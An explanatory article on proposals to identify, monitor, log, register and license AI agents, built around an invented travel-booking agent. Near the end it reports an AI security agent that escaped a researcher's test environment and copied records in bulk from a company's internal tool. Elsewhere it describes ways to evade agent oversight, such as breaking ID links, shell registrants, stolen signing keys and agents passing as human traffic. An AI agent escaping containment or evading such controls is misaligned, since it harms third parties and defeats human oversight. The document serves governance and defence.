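# Registration, activity logging and licensing of AI agents: the proposals and the objections

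## What it means to register, log or license an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools or services, with little human supervision. A chatbot can suggest a flight to Lisbon, while an agent can also search for the flight, pay for it and put it in the calendar. Of the 30 widely used agents that Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 24 were released or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025.

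Most existing AI rules apply to models, or to particular uses of AI such as hiring and lending. Several scholars and legislators now want rules for AI agents themselves. Under the various proposals, agents would carry identifiers, and firms would enter their agents in official registers, keep records of what the agents did and report accidents. The most autonomous agents would need a licence before anyone could switch them on. Little of this is law, though the European Union has enacted a register for high-risk AI systems and China registers algorithms and chatbots. Two US bills on agents were still proposals in December 2026, and most of the other schemes are academic designs or voluntary guidance.

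### The parts of an agent

Nearly every current agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more text. On its own, a model can't take actions such as buying something. It needs scaffolding, the software around the model that lets it act, which many engineers call a "harness". The scaffolding gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model replies with a next action, such as a search for flights on 3 March. The scaffolding runs the search, adds the result to the model's input and asks for another action, repeating this until the job is finished or something stops it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AutoGPT, an open-source framework that has a language model repeatedly produce its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and then an action.

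Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes voluntary guidance for companies that deploy agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives a fuller list of an agent's components: the model, its instructions, memory, planning, tools, protocols (common formats for exchanges with tools and other agents), controls, and logging. An agent will run without the last two, which are there for safety.

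IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions for each one. For example, an agent might be able to read a customer database but not change it. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself what to do, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how often a human has to approve something. Human oversight can range from approving every action to only watching, or checking the records afterwards.

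### A travel agent from a two-person firm

Suppose two people start a company that sells a travel-booking agent. They pay a large AI company for access to its model over the internet, download open-source scaffolding, write the instructions, and connect the agent to airlines, hotels and a payment service. A customer types "four days in Lisbon in March, under €900" and goes to bed. The agent can spend the customer's money up to that limit. For complicated trips it starts sub-agents to handle parts of the task, one for hotels and one for trains, and it sometimes calls an agent that another company runs.

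Six parties have a hand in that booking, and each controls and sees something different.

| Party | In the example | Controls | Can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The AI company | The model's training and updates | Text going into and out of the model |
| Scaffolding developer | Volunteers who maintain the open-source code | The code, until someone downloads it | Nothing of the firm's use |
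| Deployer | The two-person firm | Instructions, tools, spending limits, approval steps | Whatever its agent receives and sends |
| User | The customer | The goal and the budget | What the agent reports back |
| Tool providers | Airlines, hotels, the payment service | Which requests to accept | Requests sent to them |
| Compute provider | The cloud company that rents out the servers | Whether the servers run | Roughly how much computing the firm uses |

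The roles overlap in practice. The two founders are deployers, but they are also developers because they assembled the agent. Chan and colleagues would count the AI company as a deployer too, because it serves the model. The firm may also have hundreds of instances, or running copies, of the agent at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats each instance as a distinct entity because each has its own context.

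How much any one party can see varies widely between products. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffolding of its ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. HubSpot, a business-software company, sells an agent builder that runs on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to its customers. Staufer and colleagues point out that such a platform can't anticipate every setting in which its customers will use an agent, and that the customers can't inspect the model. The two-person firm is in the same position as HubSpot but has far fewer staff.

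In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) call this a "many-hands problem" and think tool providers are perhaps its hardest case. The EU's AI Act places duties on model providers, AI system providers and deployers. A company that maintains a tool for agents to call is often neither kind of provider, so the Act relies mostly on contracts to get information from such companies.

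### What a rule about the model leaves out

There is a decent case for regulating only the model. Nearly all the agents in the Index run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so evaluating a handful of models would cover much of the market. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that some safeguards work best at the model level, since fixing a model once so that it doesn't reproduce sensitive training data is more reliable than asking every downstream firm to build its own filter. The companies that train these models can also afford compliance staff, which a two-person startup can't.

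But much of what an agent does depends on things added later. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, on 44 tasks in imitation versions of five office services (email, calendar, documents, file storage and chat). Of these tasks, 24 set traps, such as a confidential file that the agent should not forward. Without added guidance, the agents completed between 0% and 8% of the ordinary tasks. They acted unsafely in only 0% to 4% of trials on the trap tasks, mainly because they could do so little. When the researchers added guides to each service and a page of general rules, success rose to between 39% and 63%, and unsafe actions rose to between 7% and 23%.

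Those gains are probably too large, because the researchers had refined their guides on the same tasks. They call the figures an upper bound. A comparison that holds the model constant is more useful to a regulator. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with the guides but without the general rules, acted unsafely in 18% of trials in OpenClaw and in 48% in Google's own command-line scaffolding. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to a "fail-open" design, which generally means that an action goes ahead when a safety check fails. But two other companies' scaffolding came within three percentage points of OpenClaw once both the guides and the rules were in place.

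Researchers disagree about whether scaffolding will matter less as models improve. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that changing only the scaffolding moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points on a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. It also found that the most capable Anthropic model tested gained the most from structured scaffolding on harder questions. By contrast, the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores for the older GPT-4o that run from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffolding, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 sit between 73.2% and 77.6%. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), that model's developers reported that its abilities carried over well across eight configurations.

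This dispute is about skill rather than permissions, so it matters less for regulation than it might seem to. Imagine a second firm that uses the same model and the same open-source code but lets its agent only look up prices. A safety report on the model would be the same for both firms, but only the first firm's agent could empty a customer's account. If anything, permissions matter more when a model performs well in any scaffolding, because it will also perform well in scaffolding with no checks.

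Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety documents for only four of the 30 agents, and they warn that documents covering only the model could falsely reassure regulators and buyers. Recent AI safety laws in California and New York don't close this gap. Both laws set duties according to the type of developer and, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, apply only to large ones, so they don't cover the travel firm.

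Someone who wants to know what the travel agent may buy, and on whose behalf, therefore needs information about the agent itself. This doesn't show that the benefits of agent-level rules outweigh their drawbacks.

### From identifiers to licences

The proposed measures range from very light to very heavy, and each is meant to help answer a particular question.

An agent identifier is a mark attached to an agent's actions that shows an agent is involved, or which one. The closest everyday precedent is the vehicle identification number, which is unique to each car. With an identifier, a hotel that received forty bookings in a minute could tell that they came from one firm's software. At present it often couldn't, because 21 of the 30 agents in the Index had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Chan and colleagues group identifiers with real-time monitoring and logs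 under the name "visibility".

An activity log is a stored record of an agent's inputs, outputs and actions, used to reconstruct what happened. If an agent delegates the booking of a Lisbon trip to sub-agents and ends up with two hotel rooms and no flight, the log should show which sub-agent booked what, and on what instruction. Aircraft carry flight recorders for the same reason. Financial regulators also link records. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, for example, collects identifying details of traders above a set volume so that it can add together their dealings across accounts and brokers.

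In an incident report, a firm discloses a harmful or dangerous event to an authority or a shared body instead of keeping it in its private records. Someone first has to work out what caused the event, which can be hard with agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists who might be to blame when an agent obeys a request it should have refused: the agent, the owner who never set access controls, the framework developers who gave it unrestricted access to the computer, and the model provider whose training left it so compliant.

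Registration is entry in an official record. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) defines it as a requirement to be known to a government agency in order to take part legally in a jurisdiction. The model is the company register, which gives anyone with a complaint a name and an address for legal papers. Registration alone does not require an agent to pass a test. A register of agents also has to define what counts as one entry. A travel firm that offers an agent could file once for the product or once for every instance, which might mean hundreds of filings a day.

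**Certification** is a finding by an independent body that an agent or its provider meets a standard. Plenty of business software is already certified, though mostly for the security of the provider's systems. HubSpot's agents come with several such certificates and a penetration test, in which outsiders try to break in, but the company has published neither the test's method nor its results. Agents also change quickly. The travel firm might update its agent and connect it to new tools within a week. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of when a single certification is enough and what should happen after such changes.

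A licence is permission that someone must get from an authority before starting an activity, and that the authority can withdraw. Doctors and lawyers work under licences. A licensing rule would stop the travel firm from taking its first booking until an official agreed. The EU's AI Act is less strict, mostly letting providers assess their own systems before sale and requiring an outside assessment only in limited circumstances.

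A law's labels don't reliably show which of these it contains. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but it evaluates each product first and can refuse it, so the registration is in effect a licence. A register of agents could also become one. If the authority can remove an entry, and businesses may deal only with listed agents, then a firm needs the authority's continuing consent to trade, even if nobody tested anything at the start. Whether a bill creates a licence depends on whether the authority can refuse permission and what the firm must stop doing if it does.

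The order above ranks the instruments only by how much power they give someone to keep an agent from running. Ranking them by how much they intrude into private life gives a different order. A register entry might hold no more than the travel firm's name and address, while a complete activity log would show where each customer slept, with whom they travelled and what they paid.

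## Identifiers, monitoring and logs: the "Visibility into AI Agents" proposal

Any scheme for keeping records on AI agents has to settle how much to collect. *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues, centers on that choice. It describes light to intrusive versions of three measures (agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs). They define "visibility" as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how.

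"Visibility into AI Agents" focuses on agents already in use, since tests before release can't cover the tools and instructions that people add afterwards. The paper concentrates on agents that a company runs for other people. That company already receives all of the agent's inputs and outputs, so it can attach identifiers to them, monitor them or log them fairly easily. All three measures are harder to apply when people run agents on their own machines, because no such company handles the inputs and outputs.

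"Visibility into AI Agents" presents these measures as options and does not call for immediate mandates. It recommends more research into their feasibility and side effects, especially on privacy and the concentration of power.

### Identifiers and agent cards

The designer of an identifier has to decide which of the agent's outputs will carry it. An agent produces text and images, and it also sends requests to other companies' software. Marking an image means adding a watermark, which a determined user can often remove. Marking a request to a payment service is simpler, since the deployer can add a line to the request's header (the part that describes the request to the computer receiving it). The decision also depends on the output's content, since a purchase may deserve an identifier when a weather lookup doesn't. The travel firm could therefore mark bookings and payments but not searches.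 That would save it some work, but an airline whose website slowed down under thousands of price searches couldn't tell who had sent them.

Another choice is who can see the identifier. In a payment, it might be visible to the bank, the seller, the company whose software connects them, or any combination of these. Other agents may also need to see it for anyone to notice problems that arise between agents.

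The designer also has to choose how specific the identifier is. The least specific kind shows only that an AI agent was involved, which is enough for someone who wants to know whether they are talking to a machine. An investigator needs an identifier that picks out a single running instance of the agent. A specific identifier is of little use if anyone can copy it, so Chan and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods for proving where it came from.

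For the Lisbon trip, an identifier might be `tripfirm-agent-7:4471`. The first half identifies the version of the firm's agent, and the second the instance working on this customer's booking. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use this two-part format in *IDs for AI Systems*, a follow-up paper. They propose changing the first half whenever the underlying model changes. The travel firm rents its model, so it would depend on its supplier to announce such changes.

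Information about what the agent may do goes on an agent card, not in the identifier. The card covers the underlying system, the particular instance, and the people and companies involved. Here is an invented card for the same trip.

| Part of the card | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Underlying system | Model and version; open-source scaffolding; link to test results; one earlier incident, a double charge in January |
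| Origin | Started directly by a customer |
| Goal | Four days in Lisbon in March, under €900 |
| Tools | Flight, train and hotel searches; payment service |
| Permissions | May spend up to €900; can't change account details |
| Lifetime | Ends with the final booking, or after 12 hours |
| Human oversight | The customer must approve any single payment above €500 |
| Sub-agents | 4472 and 4473 |
| People and companies | Customer 20816; the travel firm; the providers of the model, scaffolding and servers |

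The full list in the visibility paper also includes the goal the agent appears to be pursuing, alongside the one its user gave it, the number of people the agent could directly affect, and any humans it has interacted with. The travel agent might have interacted with a hotel receptionist, while a personal assistant that answers someone's email would have interacted with most of that person's friends and colleagues.

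*IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, is more modest. It tentatively suggests that deployers start with a system card (a developer's document describing a system and its tests), a database of incidents involving the system, and links between an instance and any other instances that it started or that started it. This seems a better place to begin, since it leaves out the customer's name and plans. But a bank would want more, because this information doesn't show whether the agent has permission to spend anything.

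### Checking actions as they happen

In real-time monitoring, software at the deployer or the tool provider examines each action and can flag or stop it. Most of the checking has to be automated because agents are too numerous and act too quickly for people to keep up. It works best for detecting violations of clear rules, such as using a forbidden tool, leaking a card number or exceeding a usage cap. The software can also check for signs that an agent has gained unusually wide reach, such as by running many sub-agents. That may be harmless in itself, but a mistake by such an agent would do more damage.

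In one example from Chan and colleagues, a deployer could flag payments above a set amount for the user to review. Banks already do something similar when they suspend an account on suspicion of fraud. "Visibility into AI Agents" adds that users could ask for a human review if the software blocks their agent.

Real-time monitoring doesn't require a permanent record. A messaging app can delete an abusive message the moment someone sends it, without keeping the rest of the conversation. This matters to business customers who don't want their trade secrets stored on another company's servers. When the visibility paper came out, some cloud companies already sold access to language models with no logging, on condition that they could still check for abuse as it happened. Google's "no logging" version still kept logs for 72 hours.

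The drawback is that the software has to recognise a problem as it happens. Suppose the travel agent books two hotel rooms by mistake, at about €400 each. Neither payment reaches the card's €500 threshold. A rule against paying for two rooms on the same night would catch the error, but someone would have to think of the rule beforehand, and it would also flag bookings by families who want two rooms.

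Other harms can't be seen by looking at any one agent. If several sellers' agents drift into keeping prices high together, each price may look reasonable by itself. Chan and colleagues also point to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading programs set off a destabilising feedback loop. In travel, customers of fifty small firms might all ask for a cheap weekend in March, sending their agents to the same airline's website in the same minute. Only the airline would see the surge, because each firm would see just a few sensible searches.

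The paper proposes monitoring indicators for a whole group, such as how closely prices move together, and using identifiers to work out which agents were dealing with one another. Calculating a correlation takes more than one price, so a group monitor has to hold data from many agents for some period, often from several companies. This weakens the main privacy advantage of real-time monitoring, which is that it needn't store anything. Someone would also have to run the monitor, and competing travel firms have little reason to hand over their customers' searches.

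### What a log adds

An activity log records what monitoring observes but does not store. The log below, also invented, shows how the customer ended up with two hotel rooms and no flight by morning.

| Time | Instance | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 22:41:07 | 4471 | Receives the request: four days in Lisbon in March, under €900 |
| 22:41:30 | 4471 | Starts sub-agent 4472 with the instruction to book a hotel for up to €420 |
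| 22:46:30 | 4471 | Has had no reply for five minutes; starts sub-agent 4473 with the same instruction |
| 22:47:05 | 4472 | Pays Hotel A €396 |
| 22:48:20 | 4473 | Pays Hotel B €410 |
| 22:49:02 | 4471 | Tries to buy a flight for €212; the spending limit blocks it, with €94 left |

Both sub-agents followed their instructions and stayed within budget. The main agent caused the problem by starting a replacement without cancelling the original. With this log, the firm could find the error in a few minutes and change its scaffolding.

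A less detailed log would have helped the travel firm less. Chan and colleagues describe logs ranging from summaries or samples of an agent's behaviour to a full record of it. Deployers could also keep separate logs for tool use, reasoning, self-criticism and memory. If the firm had recorded only payments, it would have seen the two hotel payments but not the repeated instruction. Chan and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be enough to know that an agent used a certain tool, without the exact inputs and outputs. With that kind of log, the firm would have learned little more than that two sub-agents had used the payment service. But detailed logs cost more, and analysing them takes expertise that a two-person firm may not have.

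Tool providers can keep logs too. Their logs are better for seeing what agents do to the service, while a deployer's log is better for understanding how a tool changed the agent's behaviour, but neither is complete. The payment service in the example would receive requests from 4472 and 4473 but would have no reason to connect the two unless their identifiers linked them to 4471.

The problem gets harder when an agent starts sub-agents with a different company. *Visibility into AI Agents* said there was no method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. Links between identifiers are a partial solution. *IDs for AI Systems* describes a user whose agent makes scam phone calls through sub-agents at several deployers. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call, and after victims complain, the police follow the links back to the original agent and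 its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police might be able to trace the calls through internet addresses anyway, so the IDs would mainly save time. They add that the scammer could use a deployer that doesn't issue IDs, and that even with one that does, a user can break a link by copying an old instance's inputs into a new one by hand.

Some harms take so long to appear that the agent is gone by the time anyone notices. The visibility paper gives the example of an agent that screens and interviews job applicants, decides whom to hire and then assesses how the new employees perform. If the agent is biased, the pattern may become clear only after many decisions, perhaps across several companies. Logs may therefore have to outlast the agents. An investigator may also need to combine logs from several agents, because a user can retire one agent and give its memory and instructions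 to another.

The paper doesn't set a retention period, and a single period for all agents would probably be a mistake. The travel firm could reasonably delete its logs once the time for refunds had passed, but a hiring agent's logs might matter for years. A long-lived log is weaker evidence if the company that keeps it can quietly edit it, which is an argument for making logs tamper-evident.

### The user in the agent's records

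A record of an agent that handles someone's travel, shopping and correspondence is largely a record of that person. Chan and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal, and add that agents may be easier to watch than people because so much of what agents do passes through a few deployers. A government or company could use this concentration for surveillance it could never have carried out by following people. The six lines of the sample log already include the customer's budget, the month and length of an absence from home, and two hotels where the customer might be staying.

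Much depends on who sees what. Under one fairly restrained arrangement, the Lisbon records would look like this.

| Record | Bank | Deployer (the travel firm) | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | On each payment | On every marked action | In complaints about the agent |
| Agent card | The firm's name and the agent's spending limit | All of it | General entries on the system; the rest on request |
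| Activity log | Only the bank's own payment records | All of it | Monthly totals, such as the number of double bookings; single logs on request |
| Customer's name | Yes, as the account holder | Yes | Only after an approved request |

The visibility paper offers several ways to limit the damage, and they are not equally convincing.

One option is to collect more information only where the risk is greater. A hotel search probably doesn't need the same record as a large stock trade, and this approach would cut the total amount of data considerably. But higher-risk agents often have more sensitive records. An agent that helps someone through a divorce or cancer treatment works in a high-stakes setting, and its user would especially want its logs kept private. Scaling collection to risk would leave those users with the most detailed records.

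Regulators could instead receive aggregated information. The travel firm might report that 3% of trips last month ended in a double booking, without naming anyone. Differential privacy can strengthen this protection by adding a measured amount of random noise to the totals, so that they hardly change whether or not any one person is in the data. Aggregated information works well for measuring how common a problem is, but it doesn't help to find the customer who is owed a refund or the person behind a scam.

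De-identified records keep the individual entries and remove the names, but Chan and colleagues warn that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could still help a third party identify its user. A coworker who knew which hotel the customer had stayed at for four days in Lisbon in March could probably pick out the right log.

Another reply is to keep identifiable records closed unless a regulator shows a compelling need, obtains approval from an independent adjudicator, or does both. This is probably the strongest reply, because an investigator can still find the person responsible while most records stay unread. However, it doesn't stop a thief from breaking into the travel firm's database, and *IDs for AI Systems* raises the possibility that an overreaching government could force deployers to reveal their users. Investigating harms that emerge slowly seems to require keeping logs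 for years, which makes both problems worse.

The paper also suggests data trusts as a possibility, but doesn't work out a design. In a data trust, users or representatives accountable to them would decide how others may use the data. This could restrain a deployer that wanted to sell its customers' travel histories. It's less clear how a trust would work when the user is the suspect. A scammer won't agree to release incriminating logs, so the trust would need the power to overrule its own members, which would make it much like the independent adjudicator.

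These replies all concern stored records, but an identifier can reveal information about people even if nobody reads the logs. Chan and colleagues compare it to a cookie, the small file that lets companies track a person across websites. If the airline, the hotel and the bank all receive the number 4471, they can combine their records. Using a new instance for each trip limits how much they learn, but a personal assistant that kept one number for years would reveal far more.

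Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the newest version of the idea, which is meant to address this problem and came from a 25-person workshop in August 2026. Agents would carry "pairwise pseudonymous identifiers", where "pairwise" normally means that each counterparty receives a different identifier. A third-party registry would record which person or company was responsible for the agent, and a neutral body could hold the sensitive details in escrow until a legal process required their release. Counterparties could skip the check for a small transaction and ask for more information in a risky one.

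This would make it harder for the airline and the hotel to pool information about a customer. They would also find it harder to discover that the same faulty agent had caused trouble for both, unless the registry connected the incidents for them. The registry would also become an attractive target, a danger Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge when they warn about storing ID data centrally.

### From an ID to a wider infrastructure

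A hotel that receives an identifier has to decide whether to believe it. *IDs for AI Systems* considers how someone might alter the ID on its way to the hotel, forge one in the travel firm's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption protects against alteration, and digital signatures against forgery. For reused IDs, the paper points to existing standards that tie a claim of origin to a particular piece of content. It leaves aside whether the hotel has any reason to trust the firm that issued the ID.

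Even a genuine ID can lead to outdated information. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card.

"Visibility into AI Agents" also considers why anyone would use an ID. It compares IDs to HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, which became the norm without central enforcement, partly because browsers began to warn people about sites that lacked it. A bank or a telephone company could similarly let in agents without IDs but limit how fast they may send requests. The paper recommends limited experiments of this kind, mainly where agents spend money or contact people. It also warns that if IDs became common, services might rank users by the data attached to their agents and unfairly refuse some of them, and people who didn't want an ID might be unable to manage without one.

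In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) address trust and compare agent infrastructure to road safety, where driver training helps but traffic lights and speed cameras are necessary too. They also separate identity binding and certification, which the original agent card combined. Identity binding ties an agent to a legally responsible person or company. Certification supports a claim about the agent, such as how it handles sensitive information. The agent ID can contain or point to both.

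The separation helps protect privacy. A hotel could learn that a real company is behind the travel agent without learning who the customer is, and a trusted intermediary could hold the customer's name in case of a legal dispute. Chan and colleagues still warn that reducing anonymity could be dangerous, including for whistleblowers, and that attackers could use IDs to find valuable targets and try to trick those agents into transferring money.

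Certification can be unreliable. "Visibility into AI Agents" gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. It cites Edelman (2009), who found that sites with TRUSTe's certification were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. A certificate that is easy to get is most useful to sites with something to hide. If agent certificates worked the same way, a bank might do better to ignore them.

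*Infrastructure for AI Agents* also points out that an oversight layer, which combines monitoring with a way for someone to step in, is useful to a company even if nobody else adopts one, while an agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. The travel firm could therefore benefit from monitoring immediately, but would gain nothing from an identifier until banks and hotels could read it. This is an argument for a common standard, and perhaps for a rule, but not for putting any particular amount of data behind the identifier.

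### What the makers of 30 agents disclose

The best evidence on current practice is the AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues, which describes 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. These are its main findings on identification, monitoring and safety.

| Subject | Finding, out of 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 21 had no documented default |
| Identifying the agent to websites | 7 published stable software names and internet address ranges; 6 imitated ordinary human web traffic; 1 signed its requests |
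| Showing users what the agent did | 10 gave detailed traces of actions and reasoning; 6 gave summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces |
| Usage monitoring | 12 had none, or only a notice when the user reached a limit |
| Stopping the agent | 20 documented a way to pause or stop it |
| Internal safety results | 25 disclosed none |
| Testing by outsiders | 23 had no public information |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the agent that signed its requests. A website can confirm where a request came from by checking the signature against a key OpenAI publishes. The signature is the closest thing in the Index to the identifier Chan and colleagues proposed, although it identifies the product and not the individual instance.

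The search company Perplexity takes the opposite approach with its browser agent, Comet. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching something for a user works just like a human assistant, so it needn't obey the file that websites use to tell automated visitors to keep out. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent, then filed a complaint in a US federal court. Some companies evidently see an advantage in agents that pass for people, so it is doubtful that identifiers will spread through voluntary adoption alone.

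The researchers used language models to find 95 candidate agents for the Index. They kept those that could act with little supervision, were open to the public and worked for general purposes with little setup. Each agent also needed a large public following or an important developer. Seven authors filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to make corrections. Only 23% responded, and the makers of just four agents sent substantive comments.

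The researchers found no information for 227 of the Index's 1,350 fields. Gaps were much more common in the fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 were empty. Business platforms lacked 66% of this information and chat agents lacked 44%. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight of its fields in this category. The four agents with their own safety documents were among the 13 that the AI Agent Index website counts as having frontier levels of autonomy.

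An empty field means that the researchers found no public information, so a company may well run tests that it doesn't publish. The researchers ran no experiments on the agents and read documents only in English and Mandarin. Their selection favours big companies and popular products, so the two-person travel firm would not have qualified. It also excludes specialised agents and those that companies use only internally. The snapshot is nearly a year old, and these products change every few weeks.

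Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting appears insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. Their figures support this fairly well for identification and safety testing. The evidence is weaker for monitoring and logs, because the Index mostly recorded what users could see of an agent's actions. It had no separate field for whether the deployer monitored those actions in real time or how long the deployer kept logs. A company could therefore keep complete logs of an agent's actions while showing its customers almost none of them.

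## A public register that counterparties must check

A log helps an injured party only if they can find whoever keeps it. Suppose the travel agent reserves six rooms at a Lisbon guesthouse for a wedding party and never pays. To sue, the owner needs the defendant's legal name and an address for the court papers. But the reservation came from software and may contain nothing that leads to the two people who run the firm.

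Hadfield, a professor of law and economics at Johns Hopkins University, proposes a public register showing which person or business is responsible for each agent that acts by itself in markets. Anyone dealing with an agent would have to check its entry. She published an early version of the proposal in 2024 and summarised it in a 2026 Perspective article in the journal PNAS. It is an academic proposal that leaves most details to legislators.

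### Why a court needs a name

Company registers let an unpaid supplier sue a company without first finding out who owns it. Hadfield wants a similar register for agents, mainly those that run for days or months without their users. She borrows a test from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, in which an agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent would have to order goods, set prices and perhaps hire people, and an unpaid supplier might not know whose $100,000 it was. In mid-2025, agents such as OpenAI's Operator still made users enter their own name and card details for each purchase, so the problem hardly arose. Hadfield's *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (2024) argues that tracing an agent to its user costs money even when it is possible, and that people enforce their rights less often when enforcement is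 expensive.

A register could help an injured party find a defendant, but that party could still lose the case. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that few legal systems hold people liable for things they could neither foresee nor control. If a travel firm's agent signed a one-year lease for a customer who had asked for four days in Lisbon, the firm could argue that nobody would have expected it. Legislators would have to decide separately who pays when an agent does something so unexpected.

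This is also why the scheme doesn't depend on agents having legal personhood. If the law makes users or developers liable, the register shows the guesthouse owner whom to sue. If the law instead lets agents own property and be sued in their own names, as companies can, the register has to record which agent is which and what it owns. Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance the law will move towards personhood.

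### The separate register for frontier models

In July 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly made a separate proposal, easily confused with this one, for a register of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. They suggested a starting threshold just above GPT-4. Developers would tell the government how much computing power and data they had used, where the data came from, what tests they had run and what they knew about the model's risks, but they wouldn't have to pass any test.

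Only the government would see these disclosures, because they are meant to show officials what companies are building. The agent register has to be public, since it is for people like the guesthouse owner. In the travel example, the AI company would file its model confidentially, while the public entry for the agent would presumably name the two-person firm.

### From registration to revocation

Both registers would rely on the same method of enforcement. For the travel agent, it would work roughly as follows.

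1. The firm registers the agent, giving the name of the business that answers for it and an address for legal papers.
2. When the agent tries to book a room, it presents its registration.
3. The guesthouse checks that the entry exists and is still valid. If it doesn't check, it risks a penalty.
4. If the agent breaks the law, or doesn't meet standards that legislators later set, the authority revokes the registration. The next check fails, and hotels, airlines and banks turn the agent away.

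This requirement is modelled on the rules that make employers check that a new worker is allowed to work, and banks check that a company exists before opening an account for it. Businesses do much of the checking, so the state doesn't have to hunt for every unregistered agent. Foreign firms also have a reason to register, since they can't easily sell to anyone otherwise.

Hadfield calls revocation an "off-switch" because it can quickly end an agent's economic value, though the software itself keeps running. After a revocation, the travel agent could still search for flights but couldn't buy a ticket. Revocation therefore puts pressure on whoever makes money from the agent, but only to the extent that they want to keep making money.

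The effect of revoking a registration depends on what the register counts as one agent. If one entry covers the whole product, a revocation over one faulty booking could stop the service for every customer. If each running copy has its own entry, the firm can start a new copy a minute later. Hadfield admits that defining an instance is difficult, because software can be in several places at once and can disappear and reappear. She still thinks it can be done, because the law already draws similar artificial boundaries, for example by requiring each company to have a unique name. Registering the product and its deployer, with a separate number for each instance, would probably work best, because the authority could then act against a bad version or a bad firm.

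Legal protections could also encourage people to register, without a duty to check. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a plan by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach that would give such protections to deployers who register their agent's function, data access and level of autonomy. The guesthouse would then have no work to do. But the plan would mostly attract firms that expect to need protection in court, and it would offer nothing useful to a scammer who plans never to appear there.

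### What the guesthouse would have to do

Before the guesthouse can check an agent's registration, it has to know it is dealing with an agent. Most products in the AI Agent Index had no documented practice of disclosing that they are agents. An agent that fills in a booking form with its user's name and card looks like the user. A strict duty to check would push businesses to ask every customer to prove that they are human or a registered agent, which would be a much bigger change to the internet than a register. A milder rule would punish only businesses that knew, or should have known, that they were dealing with an agent, but many businesses would then prefer not to find out.

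The cost is also hard to judge, and Hadfield doesn't estimate it. A bank that checks a company before opening an account may then earn fees for years, whereas a museum might check an agent to sell one €8 ticket. The lookup could be automatic and very cheap, but it would cost more to connect old booking software to the register, keep proof of each check and deal with breakdowns. If the register went offline for an hour, every seller would have to turn agents away or break the law.

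Large booking sites and payment companies could do the checking for small sellers, which would solve most of this problem but give those companies even more say over who can trade. Small transactions could also be exempt, as Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu suggest in their 2026 workshop design. Scammers could respond by splitting a large purchase into hundreds of small ones. To catch them, someone would have to add up an agent's purchases across many sellers, which is difficult if none of the sellers has checked which agent it is. Hadfield's register of AI models would penalise only commercial buyers who skipped the check. She states no such limit for agents, so it's unclear whether someone selling a used bicycle online would have to consult the register.

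Digital signatures make it hard to forge a registration, but an agent can still operate under someone else's. A thief could steal the travel firm's signing key and book rooms in its name until the firm noticed. An agent, or the person behind it, could also pay someone with no savings to register on its behalf. The guesthouse owner would then find a real name and address, and win a judgment against a person who can't pay. People use shell companies to exploit the same weakness in company registers.

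### Agents that don't need a bank account

The scheme works best on agents that have to buy and sell, but does little about agents that cause harm without anyone agreeing to deal with them. On 30 October 2026, an intruder copied records in bulk from an internal tool at WorkOS, a company that sells login software. According to CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*, the intruder was an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment, and WorkOS learned whose it was only because the researcher wrote in to take responsibility. A duty to check registrations would not obviously have helped, since WorkOS never chose to do business with the agent.

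In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson consider "untethered" agents, which nobody can meaningfully trace to a legally accountable person or organisation. An agent's creator may have died, released it on purpose or hidden behind a shell company. Cowen and Pearson ask whether such agents would behave better if they had money to lose. Since nobody can order an ownerless agent to register, they suggest putting pressure on the people and companies it relies on. Compute providers could demand credentials, and people who dealt with an unregistered agent could perhaps be liable for what it did.

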